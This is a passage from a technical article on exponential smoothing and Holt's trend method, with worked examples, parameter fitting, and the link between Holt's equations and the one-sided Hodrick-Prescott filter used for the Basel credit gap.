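where the smoothing parameter $\alpha$ (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. The forecast for every horizon is the current level, so the second form moves the level by a fraction $\alpha$ of the latest forecast error. Substituting the formula into itself shows that the level is a weighted sum of all past observations, with weights $\alpha$, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, $\alpha(1-\alpha)^2$ and so on into the past. With $\alpha=0.2$ these are 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128. The University of Texas' *Forecasting Theory* points out that each update needs only the new observation and the old estimate, while a moving average needs every observation in its window.

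The trouble starts when the series rises steadily. Suppose that each observation exceeds the last by $b$, with no noise, and let $g_t=y_t-\ell_t$ be the gap between the data and the level. Before the update the gap is $g_{t-1}+b$, and the update closes a fraction $\alpha$ of it, so $g_t=(1-\alpha)(g_{t-1}+b)$. The gap stops changing when

$$g=\frac{b\,(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

The level therefore lags the ramp by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps, which is one step for $\alpha=0.5$, four for 0.2 and nine for 0.1. The next observation is $b$ higher still, so the one-step forecast is too low by $b/\alpha$. If sales grow by 100 units a month and $\alpha$ is 0.2, every monthly forecast is 500 units too low for as long as the growth lasts.

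A larger $\alpha$ shortens the lag but lets more noise into the level. With independent noise, the standard deviation of the noise in the level is $\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$ times that in one observation. This ratio is a third for $\alpha=0.2$ and 58 percent for $\alpha=0.5$. Moving averages of nine and three observations have the same ratios and the same lags, four steps and one step respectively. Exponential weighting takes less computation than a moving average, but on a straight trend it offers no better compromise between lag and noise.

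### Brown, Holt and Winters

Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, traces the method to Robert G. Brown, an analyst for the US Navy during the Second World War. In 1944 Brown built a model for tracking submarines, which became part of a mechanical computing device that estimated a target's velocity and the angle at which to fire depth charges. In the 1950s he adapted the idea to data that arrive at intervals, extended it to series with a trend, and applied it to demand for spare parts. Exponential smoothing needed less stored data than moving averages, and the Navy adopted it throughout its inventory systems.

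Charles C. Holt independently developed a similar method with support from the Office of Naval Research. In a later memoir, he wrote that the method was motivated by a widespread need to forecast sales of individual products. His 1957 report on the method became well known mainly through Peter Winters's *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages* (1960), which tested the method on sales of a cooking utensil, a can of paint and prefabricated houses (measured by the cellars dug for them). *Charles Holt's report on exponentially weighted moving averages* (2004) notes that the full report remained unpublished despite being widely cited. The *International Journal of Forecasting* reprinted it as *Forecasting seasonals and trends by exponentially weighted moving averages* (2004).

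### The equations

Holt's method stores a level $\ell_t$ and a slope $b_t$. The forecast $h$ steps ahead extends them in a straight line:

$$\hat y_{t+h|t}=\ell_t+h\,b_t .$$

When an observation arrives, the method updates both numbers:

$$\ell_t=\alpha y_t+(1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}),$$

$$b_t=\beta(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1})+(1-\beta)\,b_{t-1}.$$

The level equation averages the new observation with the old line's prediction for it. Simple smoothing has no slope, so it would use the old level instead of that prediction. The slope equation averages the latest change in the level with the old slope. The weight on the latest change is $\beta$ (beta), which is also between 0 and 1. The equation uses the change in the level because the change in the raw observations is much noisier.

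An equivalent form is easier to program and to reason about. Let $e_t=y_t-(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1})$ be the error of the one-step forecast. The level equation becomes

$$\ell_t=\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}+\alpha e_t .$$

The change in the level is therefore $b_{t-1}+\alpha e_t$, and putting that into the slope equation gives

$$b_t=b_{t-1}+\alpha\beta e_t .$$

At each step, the level moves by the old slope plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the error, and the slope moves by a fraction $\alpha\beta$ of the error. *Distributional Holt-Winters* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same algebra and develops a version that forecasts whole probability distributions.

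This form also shows why the lag disappears, though only when the trend is a straight line. A persistent error would keep changing the estimated slope, so the estimates can settle only where the error is zero. If the true slope rises by $c$ at every step, the estimated slope rises by the same amount only when $\alpha\beta e=c$. This leaves a permanent forecast error of $c/(\alpha\beta)$, or $4c$ when $\alpha=\beta=0.5$.

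Symbols vary between textbooks and software, so it helps to check them before comparing sources. Gardner complains of an "appalling variety of notation" in this field, and uses $\gamma$ for the slope parameter and $\beta$ for something else. The textbook chapter *Trend methods* writes $\beta^*$ for the parameter called $\beta$ here. Some programs report the product $\alpha\beta$ as "beta", and using that number as $\beta$ in the equations above would make the slope react too slowly.

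### What the two parameters do

The parameter $\alpha$ determines how much of a forecast error the method treats as a real change in the level. At $\alpha=1$ the level equals the latest observation. The parameter $\beta$ determines how much of that change in level counts as a change in slope. At $\beta=1$ the slope is the latest change in level, and at $\beta=0$ it keeps its starting value.

*Trend methods* gives an example close to this last case. It fits Holt's method to the annual number of passengers on Australian airlines from 1990 to 2016, and the fitted $\beta$ is almost zero. The forecast for 2010 was 52.7 million passengers, but the actual number was 60.6 million. The level rose to 59.3 million, which implies an $\alpha$ of about 0.83, while the slope stayed close to 2.1 million a year, so the forecast line shifted up with almost the same steepness. If $\beta$ had been 0.5, the same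 error would have more than doubled the slope, to about 5.4 million a year.

An error of one unit changes the forecast $h$ steps ahead by $\alpha(1+\beta h)$ units, so the effect depends on both parameters. With $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, the forecast twenty steps ahead changes by 5.5 units, so a random error in one observation can become several times larger in a distant forecast. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 reduces the change to 1.5 units.

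Gardner notes that in Holt's method, old observations lose their influence over time whenever both parameters are in the usual range of 0 to 1, while some seasonal versions need further checks. With $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, the newest level gives weights of 0.50, 0.38, 0.22 and 0.09 to the four latest observations and small negative weights to the next few. The negative weights prevent lag on a ramp, as they do in the newest Hodrick-Prescott value.

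### Running it on a stream

Each update takes three lines of code, and a fourth produces the forecast:

```
error    = y - (level + slope)
level    = level + slope + alpha * error
slope    = slope + alpha * beta * error
forecast = level + h * slope
```

The program must update the level before the slope, because the level moves by the old slope. It overwrites both old values and can then discard the observation. Each update takes two multiplications and four additions or subtractions (with $\alpha\beta$ computed in advance), however long the stream has run. Past data enter the equations only through the old level and slope, so two stored numbers are enough, and any two histories that lead to the same level and slope lead to the same forecasts from then on.

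Holt's method needs little memory or computation, which was essential in 1960, when Winters wrote for companies that made monthly or weekly forecasts of tens or even hundreds of thousands of products, by hand or on an early computer. This is still useful for sensors. In *From Winding-Fault Geometry to Reliability*, Widjiantoro, Indriawati and colleagues (2026) estimate what share of the wire turns in an electric motor has short-circuited. They then apply Holt's method to the running estimates to predict when the damage will become critical, keeping only the current level and slope. The one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter can be just as fast when run through the Kalman filter, so speed alone is no reason to prefer Holt's method.

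#### Starting values

The equations need a level and a slope before the first update, and software packages differ in how they choose them. Grabocka, in *Time-series Forecasting*, sets the level to the first observation and the slope to the difference between the first two. Oracle's *Double Exponential Smoothing* also starts the level at the first observation but starts the slope at zero. When the user specifies the parameters, Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Double Exponential Smoothing* takes both values from a straight line fitted to the data. A program can also search for the starting values that minimise the forecast errors while fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$, as *Trend methods* does for the airline data.

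The difference between two observations is a poor estimate of a slope. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of that difference is $1.41\sigma$. Fitting a line through ten observations reduces it to $0.11\sigma$. An exercise in Grabocka's lecture slides shows the effect in a short series. The data are 2, −3, 3 and −2, which only swing around zero, but the first difference gives a starting slope of −5. With $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, the forecast for the fifth value is −3.16. A starting slope of zero would have given −1.42. The fifth value was 2, so both forecasts were poor, but the spurious starting slope made the first one worse.

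The influence of the starting values fades at a rate that depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, an error in the starting slope falls below 5 percent of its original size after nine observations and stays there. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, this takes 27 observations. A forecaster should therefore set aside a warm-up period, in which the method updates but nobody uses its forecasts, and make it longer when $\beta$ is small. Winters reserved the first three years of two seven-year series and the first two years of a five-year series to find starting values, which also had to include seasonal factors.

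With enough history, the choice of starting values usually makes little difference. Gardner describes a large study by Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon, who fitted exponential smoothing to the series of a well-known forecasting competition using several kinds of starting values, including those from least-squares lines and even zeros. Average accuracy on later data hardly changed. Makridakis and Hibon cautioned that an average over many series may not hold for a particular one. A forecaster should still choose carefully when the history is short, as with a new product that has six months of sales.

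#### Missing observations

When an observation is missing, the simplest rule is to set the error to zero, as SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* does for a closely related method. This adds the slope to the level and leaves the slope unchanged. If the level is 18 and the slope is 2, the new level is 20. Skipping the update would leave the level at 18, one time step out of date.

Recording the gap as a zero is far worse. With $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, the forecast of 20 would be compared with an observation of 0, and the error of −20 would lower the level to 10 and change the slope from 2 to −3. Data systems often do this, for example when a shop fails to report and the database records zero sales.

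After a long gap the stored level and slope are out of date, so the next observation should arguably get more weight than usual. Gardner describes a procedure by D. J. Wright that weights observations by their actual age, so it adjusts automatically after a gap. Critics objected that the procedure had no statistical basis and derived optimal weights instead, but both methods gave about the same results on the two series the critics analysed. In simple smoothing, when a report combines $k$ periods, the forecaster divides the total by $k$ and replaces $\alpha$ with $1-(1-\alpha)^k$, so an $\alpha$ of 0.2 becomes 0.49 for a three-day total.

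### A ramp that stops

A series without noise shows how the method reacts to a change of slope. The observations are 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 18, 18, 18, 18, 18, rising by 2 a step until time 5 and then staying flat. We set $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and start at time 1 with the correct level of 10 and the correct slope of 2. Every forecast for times 2 to 5 is exact.

| Time | Observation | One-step forecast | Error | Level | Slope | Forecast for five steps later |
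|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 2 | 28 |
| 6 | 18 | 20 | −2 | 19 | 1.5 | 26.5 |
| 7 | 18 | 20.5 | −2.5 | 19.25 | 0.875 | 23.63 |
| 8 | 18 | 20.13 | −2.13 | 19.06 | 0.34 | 20.78 |
| 9 | 18 | 19.41 | −1.41 | 18.70 | −0.01 | 18.66 |
| 10 | 18 | 18.70 | −0.70 | 18.35 | −0.18 | 17.44 |

The first effect is delay. At time 6 the data have stopped rising, but the slope estimate is still 1.5, and the forecast for time 11 is 26.5, while the true value will be 18. The slope estimate reaches zero only after four flat observations. Some delay is unavoidable, as with the offline filters, because a single low reading could also be noise.

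The second effect is that both estimates overshoot. The level peaks at 19.25, above the data's maximum of 18, because each update first adds the old slope to the previous level. The slope then falls below zero even though the series never declines. At time 9 the slope is nearly correct, but the level is still 0.70 too high, so the next forecast is also too high and its error pushes the slope down again. If the plateau continues, the slope reaches its minimum of −0.22 at time 11, the level drops below 18 at time 12, and the slope returns to about zero around time 15. The slope error grows in distant forecasts, and at time 11 the forecast for twenty steps later is 13.6.

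Holt's slope term improves the estimate during the ramp but makes it worse just after the ramp ends, as a comparison with simple exponential smoothing shows. Starting at 10 with $\alpha=0.5$, simple smoothing has a level of only 16.1 at time 5, when Holt's level is exactly right. At time 7 its level is 17.5, which is closer to the true value of 18 than Holt's 19.25, and it approaches 18 from below without passing it.

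#### A smaller β

With $\beta=0.1$ and the same $\alpha$, the slope estimates from time 6 to time 10 are 1.90, 1.76, 1.59, 1.43 and 1.28. They never fall below zero however long the plateau lasts, but take eight flat observations to drop below half the original slope. At time 10, the five-step-ahead forecast is 25.9, compared with 17.4 for $\beta=0.5$.

The one-step errors caused by the delay must add up to $-2/(\alpha\beta)$, whatever path they take, because the slope estimate eventually has to fall by 2 and each unit of error moves it by $\alpha\beta$. The sum is −8 for $\beta=0.5$ and −40 for $\beta=0.1$.

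On this series the larger $\beta$ looks better at almost every step, but only because there is no noise. Suppose instead that the trend is a straight line and the observations have independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. After a long run, the standard error of the slope is $0.30\sigma$ with $\beta=0.5$ and $0.06\sigma$ with $\beta=0.1$. The standard error of the trend forecast five steps ahead is $2.0\sigma$ with $\beta=0.5$, twice that of a single observation, and $0.87\sigma$ with $\beta=0.1$.

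There is an exact limit below which the slope no longer overshoots after a change like this one:

$$\beta\le\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-\alpha}\bigr)^2}{\alpha}.$$

The limit is 0.17 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.06 for $\alpha=0.2$. *Response-Variance Tradeoffs in Adaptive Forecasting* (1973) found that commonly used parameter values lie beyond this limit, in the region where the estimates oscillate. Just above the limit the oscillation is too small to notice, so the limit helps predict how a given $\beta$ will behave after a turn but doesn't rule out larger values.

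Brown's version of the method is exactly at this limit. Brown smoothed the series once and then smoothed the result again with the same parameter $a$. On a ramp, the second series lags twice as far behind the data as the first, so doubling the first and subtracting the second cancels the lag. This is Holt's method with $\alpha=a(2-a)$ and $\alpha\beta=a^2$. *Dynamics of Exponential Smoothing with Trend and Seasonal Terms* concludes that this version responds to changes as fast as possible without overshoot.

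Knowledge about the series can also prevent a false reversal. A short-circuited winding does not repair itself, so Widjiantoro and colleagues replace any negative slope with zero. In the example above, this would have held the slope at zero from time 9 onwards, and the level would have come down to 18 without dropping below it. The same restriction would harm a sales forecast, because sales can fall.

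### No revisions, but still an error

Holt's method never revises a past value. Its level for time 7 stays at 19.25 no matter how many later observations equal 18. A chart of its past levels can therefore look more reliable than a chart from a filter that revises its latest values as new observations arrive.

On the earlier series 0, 0, 3, 0, the fourth observation lowered the Hodrick-Prescott value at time 3 from 2.57 to 1.27. Holt's method, started at a level and slope of zero with $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, gives a level of 1.5 at time 3, and the fourth observation does not revise it. That observation is used only to compute the level at time 4, which is 1.13, and to update the slope from 0.75 to 0.19.

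The size of the revisions therefore does not show whether a filter is better than Holt's method. The error in Holt's newest value does not disappear as the series grows. On a straight trend with independent noise, the standard error of the level settles at $0.67\sigma$ for $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, and lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 reduces it to $0.60\sigma$. A least-squares line would keep improving with more data, but Holt's method gives old observations less weight so that it can follow a trend that bends.

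Rerunning Holt's method with refitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changes its past estimates. Storing each day's level, slope and parameters lets you recover the forecast made that day.

The one-step forecast errors still provide the evidence of error that revisions would have given. In the ramp example, all six errors from time 6 to time 11 are negative. If the slope had not changed, the errors would usually switch sign more often, so a long run of errors with the same sign is a sign that the stored slope is out of date.

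## Choosing Holt's parameters, and the link to the Hodrick-Prescott filter

Forecasters usually set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the pair of values that would have forecast the past best. A program starts with trial values, runs Holt's updates through the history and records the one-step error $e_t$ at each date. It leaves out the warm-up period and averages the squares of the remaining $n$ errors, which gives the mean squared error

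$$\text{MSE}_1(\alpha,\beta)=\frac1n\sum_t e_t^2 .$$

The computer then repeats this with other parameter values until it finds the lowest average. No formula gives the minimum, because each error depends on all earlier updates, but a computer can easily try 400 pairs on a grid with steps of 0.05 and then search more finely around the best one. If the errors are independent and normal with constant variance, this choice also maximises the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model, as the textbook chapter *Estimation and model selection* notes.

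On the ramp that stopped in the previous section, the squared errors add up to 17.2 for $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and to 42.1 for $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ the sum is only 4, because the forecast then repeats the latest change in the data and is wrong only at the turn. These values do best because the series has no noise. If the observations had independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, every one-step forecast of the trend would have a standard error of $2.2\sigma$ with these values. The criterion selects the best compromise for the mixture of noise and turns in the history, so the history has to contain some of both.

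*Exponential Smoothing for Time Series of Random Objects* (2026) shows that, in simple smoothing, a wrong $\alpha$ raises the expected squared one-step error by at least the average squared distance between the level it produces and the level the true $\alpha$ would have produced. A wrong $\alpha$ that produces nearly the same level may therefore raise the error only slightly, and the right value is then hard to identify from the data. Short histories make this worse. *Pure Shrinkage Estimator for Exponential Smoothing Models* warns that the usual fit may follow the noise in a short series and so forecast poorly.

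### Bounds

Most programs keep both parameters between 0 and 1, where each update is an average of old and new information. The forecasts also remain stable over a wider range. In Holt's method, the influence of old observations dies out whenever

$$0<\alpha<2\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0<\alpha\beta<4-2\alpha .$$

An $\alpha$ above 1 moves the level past the newest observation, which is rarely sensible for a noisy series. Hyndman, Akram and Archibald (2007), in *The admissible parameter space for exponential smoothing models*, found that the 0-to-1 limits do not guarantee stability for every exponential smoothing model. R's standard exponential smoothing function applies both the 0-to-1 limits and the stability limits by default (R Documentation, *ets {forecast}*).

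A fitted value at the limit of its allowed range is worth checking. A fitted $\beta$ of zero means that a slope that never changed gave the best forecasts of the past data. The series may really have a constant slope, or the history may be too short to contain a change of slope.

### The horizon changes the answer

A shop that orders stock a week ahead cares about the seven-step error, and the parameters that minimise the one-step error may not minimise that one. The forecaster can instead minimise the average squared error at horizon $h$,

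$$\text{MSE}_h(\alpha,\beta)=\text{average of }\bigl(y_t-\hat y_{t|t-h}\bigr)^2 .$$

Suppose, for example, that we apply simple smoothing to a series that fluctuates around a fixed mean, and that on average 80 percent of any deviation remains at the next step. The best $\alpha$ is then 0.88 for forecasts one step ahead, 0.71 for two steps and 0.43 for three. From four steps on it is zero, which means forecasting the long-run mean. Most of a deviation remains after one step, so the level should follow it, but after four steps too little remains for this to help. Using 0.88 to forecast five steps ahead would give a mean squared error 31 percent higher than always forecasting the mean.

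The horizon matters here because the model is wrong. Simple smoothing assumes that part of each surprise is permanent, but in this series every surprise fades. McElroy and Wildi (2013), in *Multi-step-ahead estimation of time series models*, proved that when the model is correct, the true parameters minimize a multi-step criterion based on the long-run average error. With the right model and enough data, every horizon therefore leads to the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

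Kourentzes and Trapero (2018), in *On the use of multi-step cost functions for generating forecasts*, compared three ways of fitting parameters on daily sales from an American supermarket chain: the usual one-step fit, a separate fit for each horizon, and a single fit that minimised the average error over all horizons. They used 728 series, covering seven product categories in 104 stores, and forecast one to seven days ahead over the last 192 days. Compared with the usual fit, separate fits reduced the mean absolute error by about 4 percent overall, and the averaged fit reduced it by about 6 percent. Most of the averaged fit's advantage over separate fits came from one category, the stores' most valued products, where it cut the error by 21 percent. Separate fits did better in five of the other six categories, but they took more than seven times as long to compute as the usual fit. The averaged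 fit took no longer than the usual one.

The mean fitted $\alpha$ was just under 0.4 for the one-step criterion and fell steadily as the horizon grew. Kourentzes and Trapero explain this as shrinkage, a pull of the estimates towards zero. If Holt's model holds and the one-step errors have variance $\sigma_e^2$, the variance of the error $h$ steps ahead is

$$\sigma_e^2\Bigl(1+\alpha^2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}(1+\beta j)^2\Bigr).$$

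For $h=5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, this is 6.4 times the one-step variance with $\beta=0.5$ and 2.6 times with $\beta=0.1$. A five-step criterion therefore penalises large parameters more than a one-step criterion does, and it penalises $\beta$ most heavily. The argument is incomplete because it holds $\sigma_e^2$ fixed, although changing the parameters also changes the one-step errors. Svetunkov, Kourentzes and Killick (2023), in *Multi-step Estimators and Shrinkage Effect in Time Series Models*, nevertheless regard shrinkage as the main benefit of multi-step fitting. However, Svetunkov and Kourentzes warn in *Model parameter estimation with trace forecast likelihood* that the parameters "overshrink" when the model is correct. Given McElroy and Wildi's proof, this must be a problem of limited data.

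The supermarket test supports multi-step fitting for exponential smoothing in general more than for Holt's method in particular. Nearly all of the series needed seasonal terms, and the selection procedure chose plain Holt for none of them. But the reasoning applies even more strongly to Holt, since an error in the slope grows with the horizon. A forecaster who uses a range of horizons can reasonably start with the averaged criterion, which R's function offers for up to 30 steps. However, a history of $n$ observations contains $h-1$ fewer errors at horizon $h$ than at one step. With three years of monthly sales and a twelve-month horizon, that removes almost a third of the errors, and the remaining ones overlap heavily.

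### How often to refit

Holt's method updates the level and slope with every observation, even when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay fixed, so the forecaster can refit these parameters much less often. Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, compared schedules ranging from choosing and refitting the model at every review to never updating it, using two large collections of monthly and daily series. Intermediate schedules, such as re-estimating some parameters while keeping the form of the model, were about as accurate as complete updating or better, and took much less computing. Frequent refitting also makes forecasts less stable, because the parameters change for reasons that have little to do with the newest observation.

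Models that each learn from a single series seem to need refitting more than models trained on many series at once. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that models trained on many series often kept their accuracy over a wide range of retraining schedules, and attributes this to what they learn across series. Holt's method learns from a single series, so never refitting it is riskier. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) argues for reconsidering the choice of model when the forecasts warrant it, rather than on a fixed schedule. For Holt's method, it is sensible to refit occasionally, such as once a month for daily data, and sooner if the one-step errors keep the same sign for a long time.

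### From the Hodrick-Prescott filter to Holt's equations

The Hodrick-Prescott (HP) filter has a single parameter, $\lambda$, but when it runs in real time, it turns into Holt's method with a particular pair of values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The reason lies in the probability model that Hodrick and Prescott used to choose 1600:

$$y_t=\tau_t+c_t,\qquad \tau_t=\tau_{t-1}+\delta_t,\qquad \delta_t=\delta_{t-1}+v_t .$$

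Each observation is the trend plus noise $c_t$, and the slope $\delta_t$ follows a random walk, changing by an unpredictable amount $v_t$ at each step. Both $c_t$ and $v_t$ have mean zero and constant variances, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and are uncorrelated over time and with each other. Given the whole series, the best linear estimate of the trend is the HP trend with $\lambda=\sigma_1^2/\sigma_2^2$.

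The Kalman filter gives the best estimate from data up to time $t$. At each step, it extends a straight line from its current level and slope, compares the result with the new observation, and corrects the level and slope by fractions of the error. Holt's equations, in their error form, make the same corrections with constant fractions $\alpha$ and $\alpha\beta$. The Kalman filter's fractions start large, while the trend is still very uncertain, then settle at constant values that depend only on $\lambda$.

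Comparing second differences of the data gives the constants. Under the HP model, the second difference is

$$y_t-2y_{t-1}+y_{t-2}=v_t+c_t-2c_{t-1}+c_{t-2}.$$

Its covariance with its own value one step earlier is $-4\sigma_1^2$, and two steps earlier it is $\sigma_1^2$. Holt's equations express the same quantity in terms of forecast errors:

$$y_t-2y_{t-1}+y_{t-2}=e_t-(2-\alpha-\alpha\beta)\,e_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,e_{t-2}.$$

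When the filter is optimal, its errors are uncorrelated with each other and have a constant variance $\sigma_e^2$. Matching the covariances at two steps and at one step then gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_e^2=\sigma_1^2,\qquad (2-\alpha-\alpha\beta)(2-\alpha)\,\sigma_e^2=4\sigma_1^2 .$$

Dividing the second equation by the first eliminates the variances and leaves $(2-\alpha-\alpha\beta)(2-\alpha)=4(1-\alpha)$, which simplifies to

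$$\beta=\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}.$$

For $\lambda$, add up the covariances at all lags, positive and negative. The HP side gives $(\sigma_2^2+6\sigma_1^2)-8\sigma_1^2+2\sigma_1^2=\sigma_2^2$. On Holt's side the sum is $\sigma_e^2$ times the square of the summed coefficients, and the coefficients add up to $\alpha\beta$. So $\sigma_2^2=(\alpha\beta)^2\sigma_e^2$, and

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_2^2}=\frac{1-\alpha}{(\alpha\beta)^2}=\frac{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^4}.$$

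For quarterly data, setting $\alpha=0.2$ in the formula gives $0.8\times1.8^2/0.2^4=1620$, so 1600 corresponds to an $\alpha$ just above 0.2. This $\alpha$ matches the newest observation's weight in the newest HP value, which is about 20 percent.

| $\lambda$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Usual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.62 | none, shown for comparison |
| 6.25 | 0.60 | 0.43 | annual data |
| 1,600 | 0.20 | 0.11 | quarterly data |
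| 129,600 | 0.072 | 0.037 | monthly data |
| 400,000 | 0.055 | 0.028 | quarterly credit data |

For large penalties $\lambda$, $\alpha$ is roughly $1.4/\lambda^{1/4}$, so $\lambda$ must rise sixteenfold to halve $\alpha$. This is why fairly large errors in $\lambda$ do only moderate damage.

In the settled filter, the observation $j$ steps back has weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{j/2}\cos(jm)$ in the newest trend value, where $m$ is the small angle whose sine is $\beta$. With $\lambda=1600$, the weights become negative after 14 quarters. The cosine means that the estimates always overshoot after a turn, because the HP value of $\beta$ is above the limit for a smooth response at every $\alpha$. If a long steady rise stops, the slope estimate with $\lambda=1600$ takes about 21 quarters to reach zero and then falls below it by about 4 percent of the old slope.

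Alfaro and Drehmann (2022) published this correspondence for economists in *The Holt-Winters filter and the one-sided HP filter*, with a mapping from $\lambda$ to Holt's parameters and a formula for the weights. Their "Holt-Winters filter" tracks a level and a slope, and they stress that anyone with a spreadsheet can calculate the trend. They tested it on the ratio of credit to gross domestic product (GDP), for which bank regulators use the one-sided HP filter. The two trends differed negligibly, whichever starting values they used for Holt's method, and most of the differences were at the beginning of the sample.

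The derivation explains that pattern. Early in the sample, the one-sided filter's weights have not yet reached their long-run values. When $\lambda=400{,}000$, the newest observation has a long-run weight of 5.5 percent, but after 40 quarters its weight is still at least 9.6 percent, the weight it would have in a least-squares line. Holt's method uses 5.5 percent from the start. The two estimators therefore differ when the history is short, and they agree only after several decades of quarterly data at this $\lambda$, or after a few years at $\lambda=1600$.

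### What the data say about λ

If the HP model were true, we could estimate $\lambda$ from the data instead of setting it by convention. Hamilton did this by maximum likelihood for thirteen quarterly US series and got 0.25 for GDP, 0.94 for consumption, 1.4 for the S&P 500 and 0.02 for employment. The highest estimate, 9.6 for a real interest rate, is still far below the conventional 1600. With $\lambda=1$ the trend hardly differs from the data.

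The estimated smoothing parameter for GDP corresponds to $\alpha=0.88$ and $\beta=0.79$. Since the likelihood depends on one-step forecast errors, a forecaster would get roughly these values by fitting Holt's method to GDP one quarter ahead with $\beta$ constrained to equal $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$. The estimated smoothing parameter is low because the model allows only white noise around the trend. A recession lasts for several quarters, so the model can fit it only as a movement of the trend. Economists use 1600 because they choose to count recessions as part of the cycle, and so want them to appear in the remainder.

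Hamilton's result therefore refutes the claim that 1600 is statistically optimal under the HP model, but it does not make $\lambda=1$ a good choice for forecasting. When the model is wrong, a value chosen to fit one-step-ahead forecasts can do poorly at longer horizons, as in the example of the fading deviations. For the S&P 500, the estimate of $\lambda=1.4$ corresponds to $\alpha=0.74$ and $\beta=0.58$. With these values, an unexpected price rise of 10 percent would raise the forecast for a year later by about 25 percent. Share prices behave much like a random walk, for which the forecast should rise by only 10 percent.

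### The one-sided filter is not the two-sided filter in real time

Wolf, Mokinski and Schüler (2020) show in *On adjusting the one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter* that the one-sided and two-sided filters behave differently with the same $\lambda$, although many economists expect the same kind of cycle from both. The cycle is the economists' name for what remains after subtracting the trend. The paper measures how much of the variance of a regular wave each filter leaves in the cycle. For a wave of 17 years, with $\lambda=1600$, the two-sided filter leaves 1 percent and the one-sided filter 8 percent. For fast fluctuations, the two-sided filter leaves nearly all of the variance, but the one-sided filter leaves only about 80 percent.

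The cycle loses some of the fast fluctuations because, in Holt's form of the filter, the level moves towards each new observation by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error. Part of every fast movement therefore ends up in the trend, and the share of variance left in the cycle is close to $1-\alpha$.

To imitate a two-sided filter with $\lambda=1600$, Wolf and colleagues propose running the one-sided filter with $\lambda=650$ and multiplying the resulting cycle by 1.15. The lower $\lambda$ makes the trend follow slow movements more closely, and the multiplication restores the amplitude of fast movements in the cycle. The mapping above gives $\alpha=0.245$ for $\lambda=650$, so $1/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ is 1.15, their scaling factor.

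In annual US data from 1880 to 2016, the unadjusted one-sided filter made the credit cycle appear 1.7 times as volatile as the business cycle, while the two-sided and adjusted one-sided filters both gave a ratio of about 1.2. But the adjustment reproduces only the size and persistence of the two-sided cycle, not its timing. For quarterly US GDP, the correlation with the two-sided cycle was 0.54 before the adjustment and 0.44 after it. Raising $\lambda$ to about 17,000 instead increased the correlation to 0.64, but left more slow movement in the cycle. A lower $\lambda$ is therefore better for comparing volatilities, and a higher one is better for predicting the value that the two-sided filter will eventually give for today's cycle.

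Ganev (2020), in *Real-Time vs. Full-Sample Performance of One-Sided and Two-Sided HP Filters*, studied the GDP of 27 European Union countries and was more critical of the one-sided filter. Ganev argues that it spreads the end-point bias over the whole series instead of removing it, since every value in a one-sided series was once an end point. This is a good reason to use the two-sided filter for describing history. But a forecaster has only end points to work with, and a one-sided series at least records what was available at each date.

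### The Basel credit gap

The one-sided HP filter has its greatest practical influence in bank regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel III standards introduced a countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks must build up when credit is growing dangerously fast. Regulators' reference indicator for the buffer is the credit gap, which is the credit-to-GDP ratio minus its one-sided HP trend, computed with $\lambda=400{,}000$ for quarterly data.

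According to SEACEN's *Credit where credit is due*, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe first used the value 400,000, reasoning that much smoother trends better capture slow, cumulative deviations. It is close to $1600\times4^4=409{,}600$, the value for a cycle four times as long as the business cycle. The case for the indicator rests on its record of warnings. Kauko and Tolo (2020) cite a study of G20 and OECD economies between 1980 and 2009, by Mathias Drehmann and colleagues, in which 400,000 gave the most accurate early signs of banking crises. They also cite two later studies in which the gap would have been highly useful as a warning.

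This is a better argument than convention because it is based on how well the filter predicts what regulators want to predict. But the sample used to select 400,000 includes the 2008 crisis, which is then counted as one of the indicator's successes. A fair test needs crises that were not used to choose the value, and such crises are rare.

Karagedikli and Rummel (2020) object that the trend gives high weights to data up to ten years old, which may belong to a different financial regime. The weight formula confirms the long memory, since an observation from ten years ago has 14 percent of the weight of the newest one and the weights stay positive for 14 years. Suppose the credit ratio has risen by one percentage point a quarter for decades and then levels off. The trend keeps rising for another seven years, and by then the gap is about −11 percentage points, although credit has not fallen.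 In a new lending boom at that time, the ratio would have to rise about 11 points more than the trend before the gap became positive.

Other critics of the filter focus on revisions. Quast finds that revisions continue as data accumulate, even after the one-sided and two-sided filters have converged, and warns that this can damage a regulator's credibility. Galardo (2021), using data from 26 countries between 1971 and 2018, calls the one-sided filter's limitations serious and pervasive, but fixable. *Measuring Credit Gaps* (2026), from the Eurasian Fund for Stabilization and Development, proposes keeping the one-sided filter but letting experts restrict its trend after inspecting the two-sided one. It also chooses $\lambda$ to suit the credit cycle. The restrictions add judgement where the data are weakest, which may help in countries with short data histories but makes the indicator harder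 to test.

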